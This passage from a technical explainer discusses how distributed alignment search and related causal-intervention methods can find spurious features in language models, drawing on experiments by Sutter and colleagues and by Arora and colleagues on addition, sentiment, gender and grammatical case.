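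The gender example easily satisfies the first condition, but the addition example doesn't, because carrying a one means adding ten to the answer. The claim that the carry feature is a parasite therefore depends on the geometry and the other experiments.

A small loss after ablation doesn't prove that the model ignores the plane, because language models can compensate for missing components, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. A backup might supply the carry when ablation removes it but not correct it when a swap makes it wrong. The model may also have used the carry before layer 20 and kept an unused copy, as BERT's noun vectors keep number information after passing it to the verb.

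In a more informative variant of the addition task, Sutter and colleagues kept the carry as the property to read but trained the swap to change the answer by some other amount *n*. The swap worked at least 96.6% of the time for every *n* from 1 to 9. No sensible procedure for addition uses the carry to add or subtract 7, so the method would probably have succeeded on the original task even if the model didn't use the carry to add ten. The original swap's success is therefore poor evidence that it does. But this result doesn't rule out that the model uses the original feature, and the model could still represent the carry in a nonlinear form.

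They also made the topic of a review appear to control its sentiment. They trained the swap to link entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative. Putting the value from a favourable review of a breakfast into a favourable review of a concert should make Llama more likely to call the sentiment negative. The average log odds-ratio was 3.6, equivalent to multiplying the relative odds by about 37. But swaps between two words of the same kind, which should have changed nothing, also affected the answer, so a test that included them would have exposed this feature.

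Swap tests of grammatical case have a similar weakness. If "he" belongs at the start of the sentence and "him" at the end in every test pair, a search could read the position of the missing word and write to a direction that controls the choice between "he" and "him". Pairs in which position and case conflict would show whether the search had used position, but not whether the model itself uses case to make that choice, because a search could also read case information that the model uses only for something else.

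### Rotations and standard practice

In the addition result, DAS found a false carry feature only with a richer map than the plain rotation it normally uses, and Sutter and colleagues know of no other work that uses their exact map. But researchers have reason to try richer maps when rotations fail, since some models seem to store information nonlinearly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes DAS with a general invertible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

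Rotations aren't immune either. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the gender test on two other models, the best log odds-ratios were as follows.

| Model | Plain rotation | Richer map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT2-medium, a plain rotation multiplied the relative odds of a plural verb by about 13, and the richer map did no better. That effect is sizeable for a connection that doesn't exist in English, but it is smaller than the effect of real number agreement in Pythia and may not be enough to make the model prefer "are". Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotation had found a parasite in this model.

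Arora and colleagues found that ordinary DAS, with a single direction, could make models produce arbitrary outputs, so they compared its effect on real grammatical tasks with its effect on an arbitrary mapping, much as Hewitt and Liang did with random tags. In Pythia-1b, DAS had an average log odds-ratio of 10.74 on the real tasks, compared with 3.66 for directions from linear probes. After adjustment for the arbitrary mapping, DAS scored 3.34 and the probes 4.24. The probes also scored higher in every other tested Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters.
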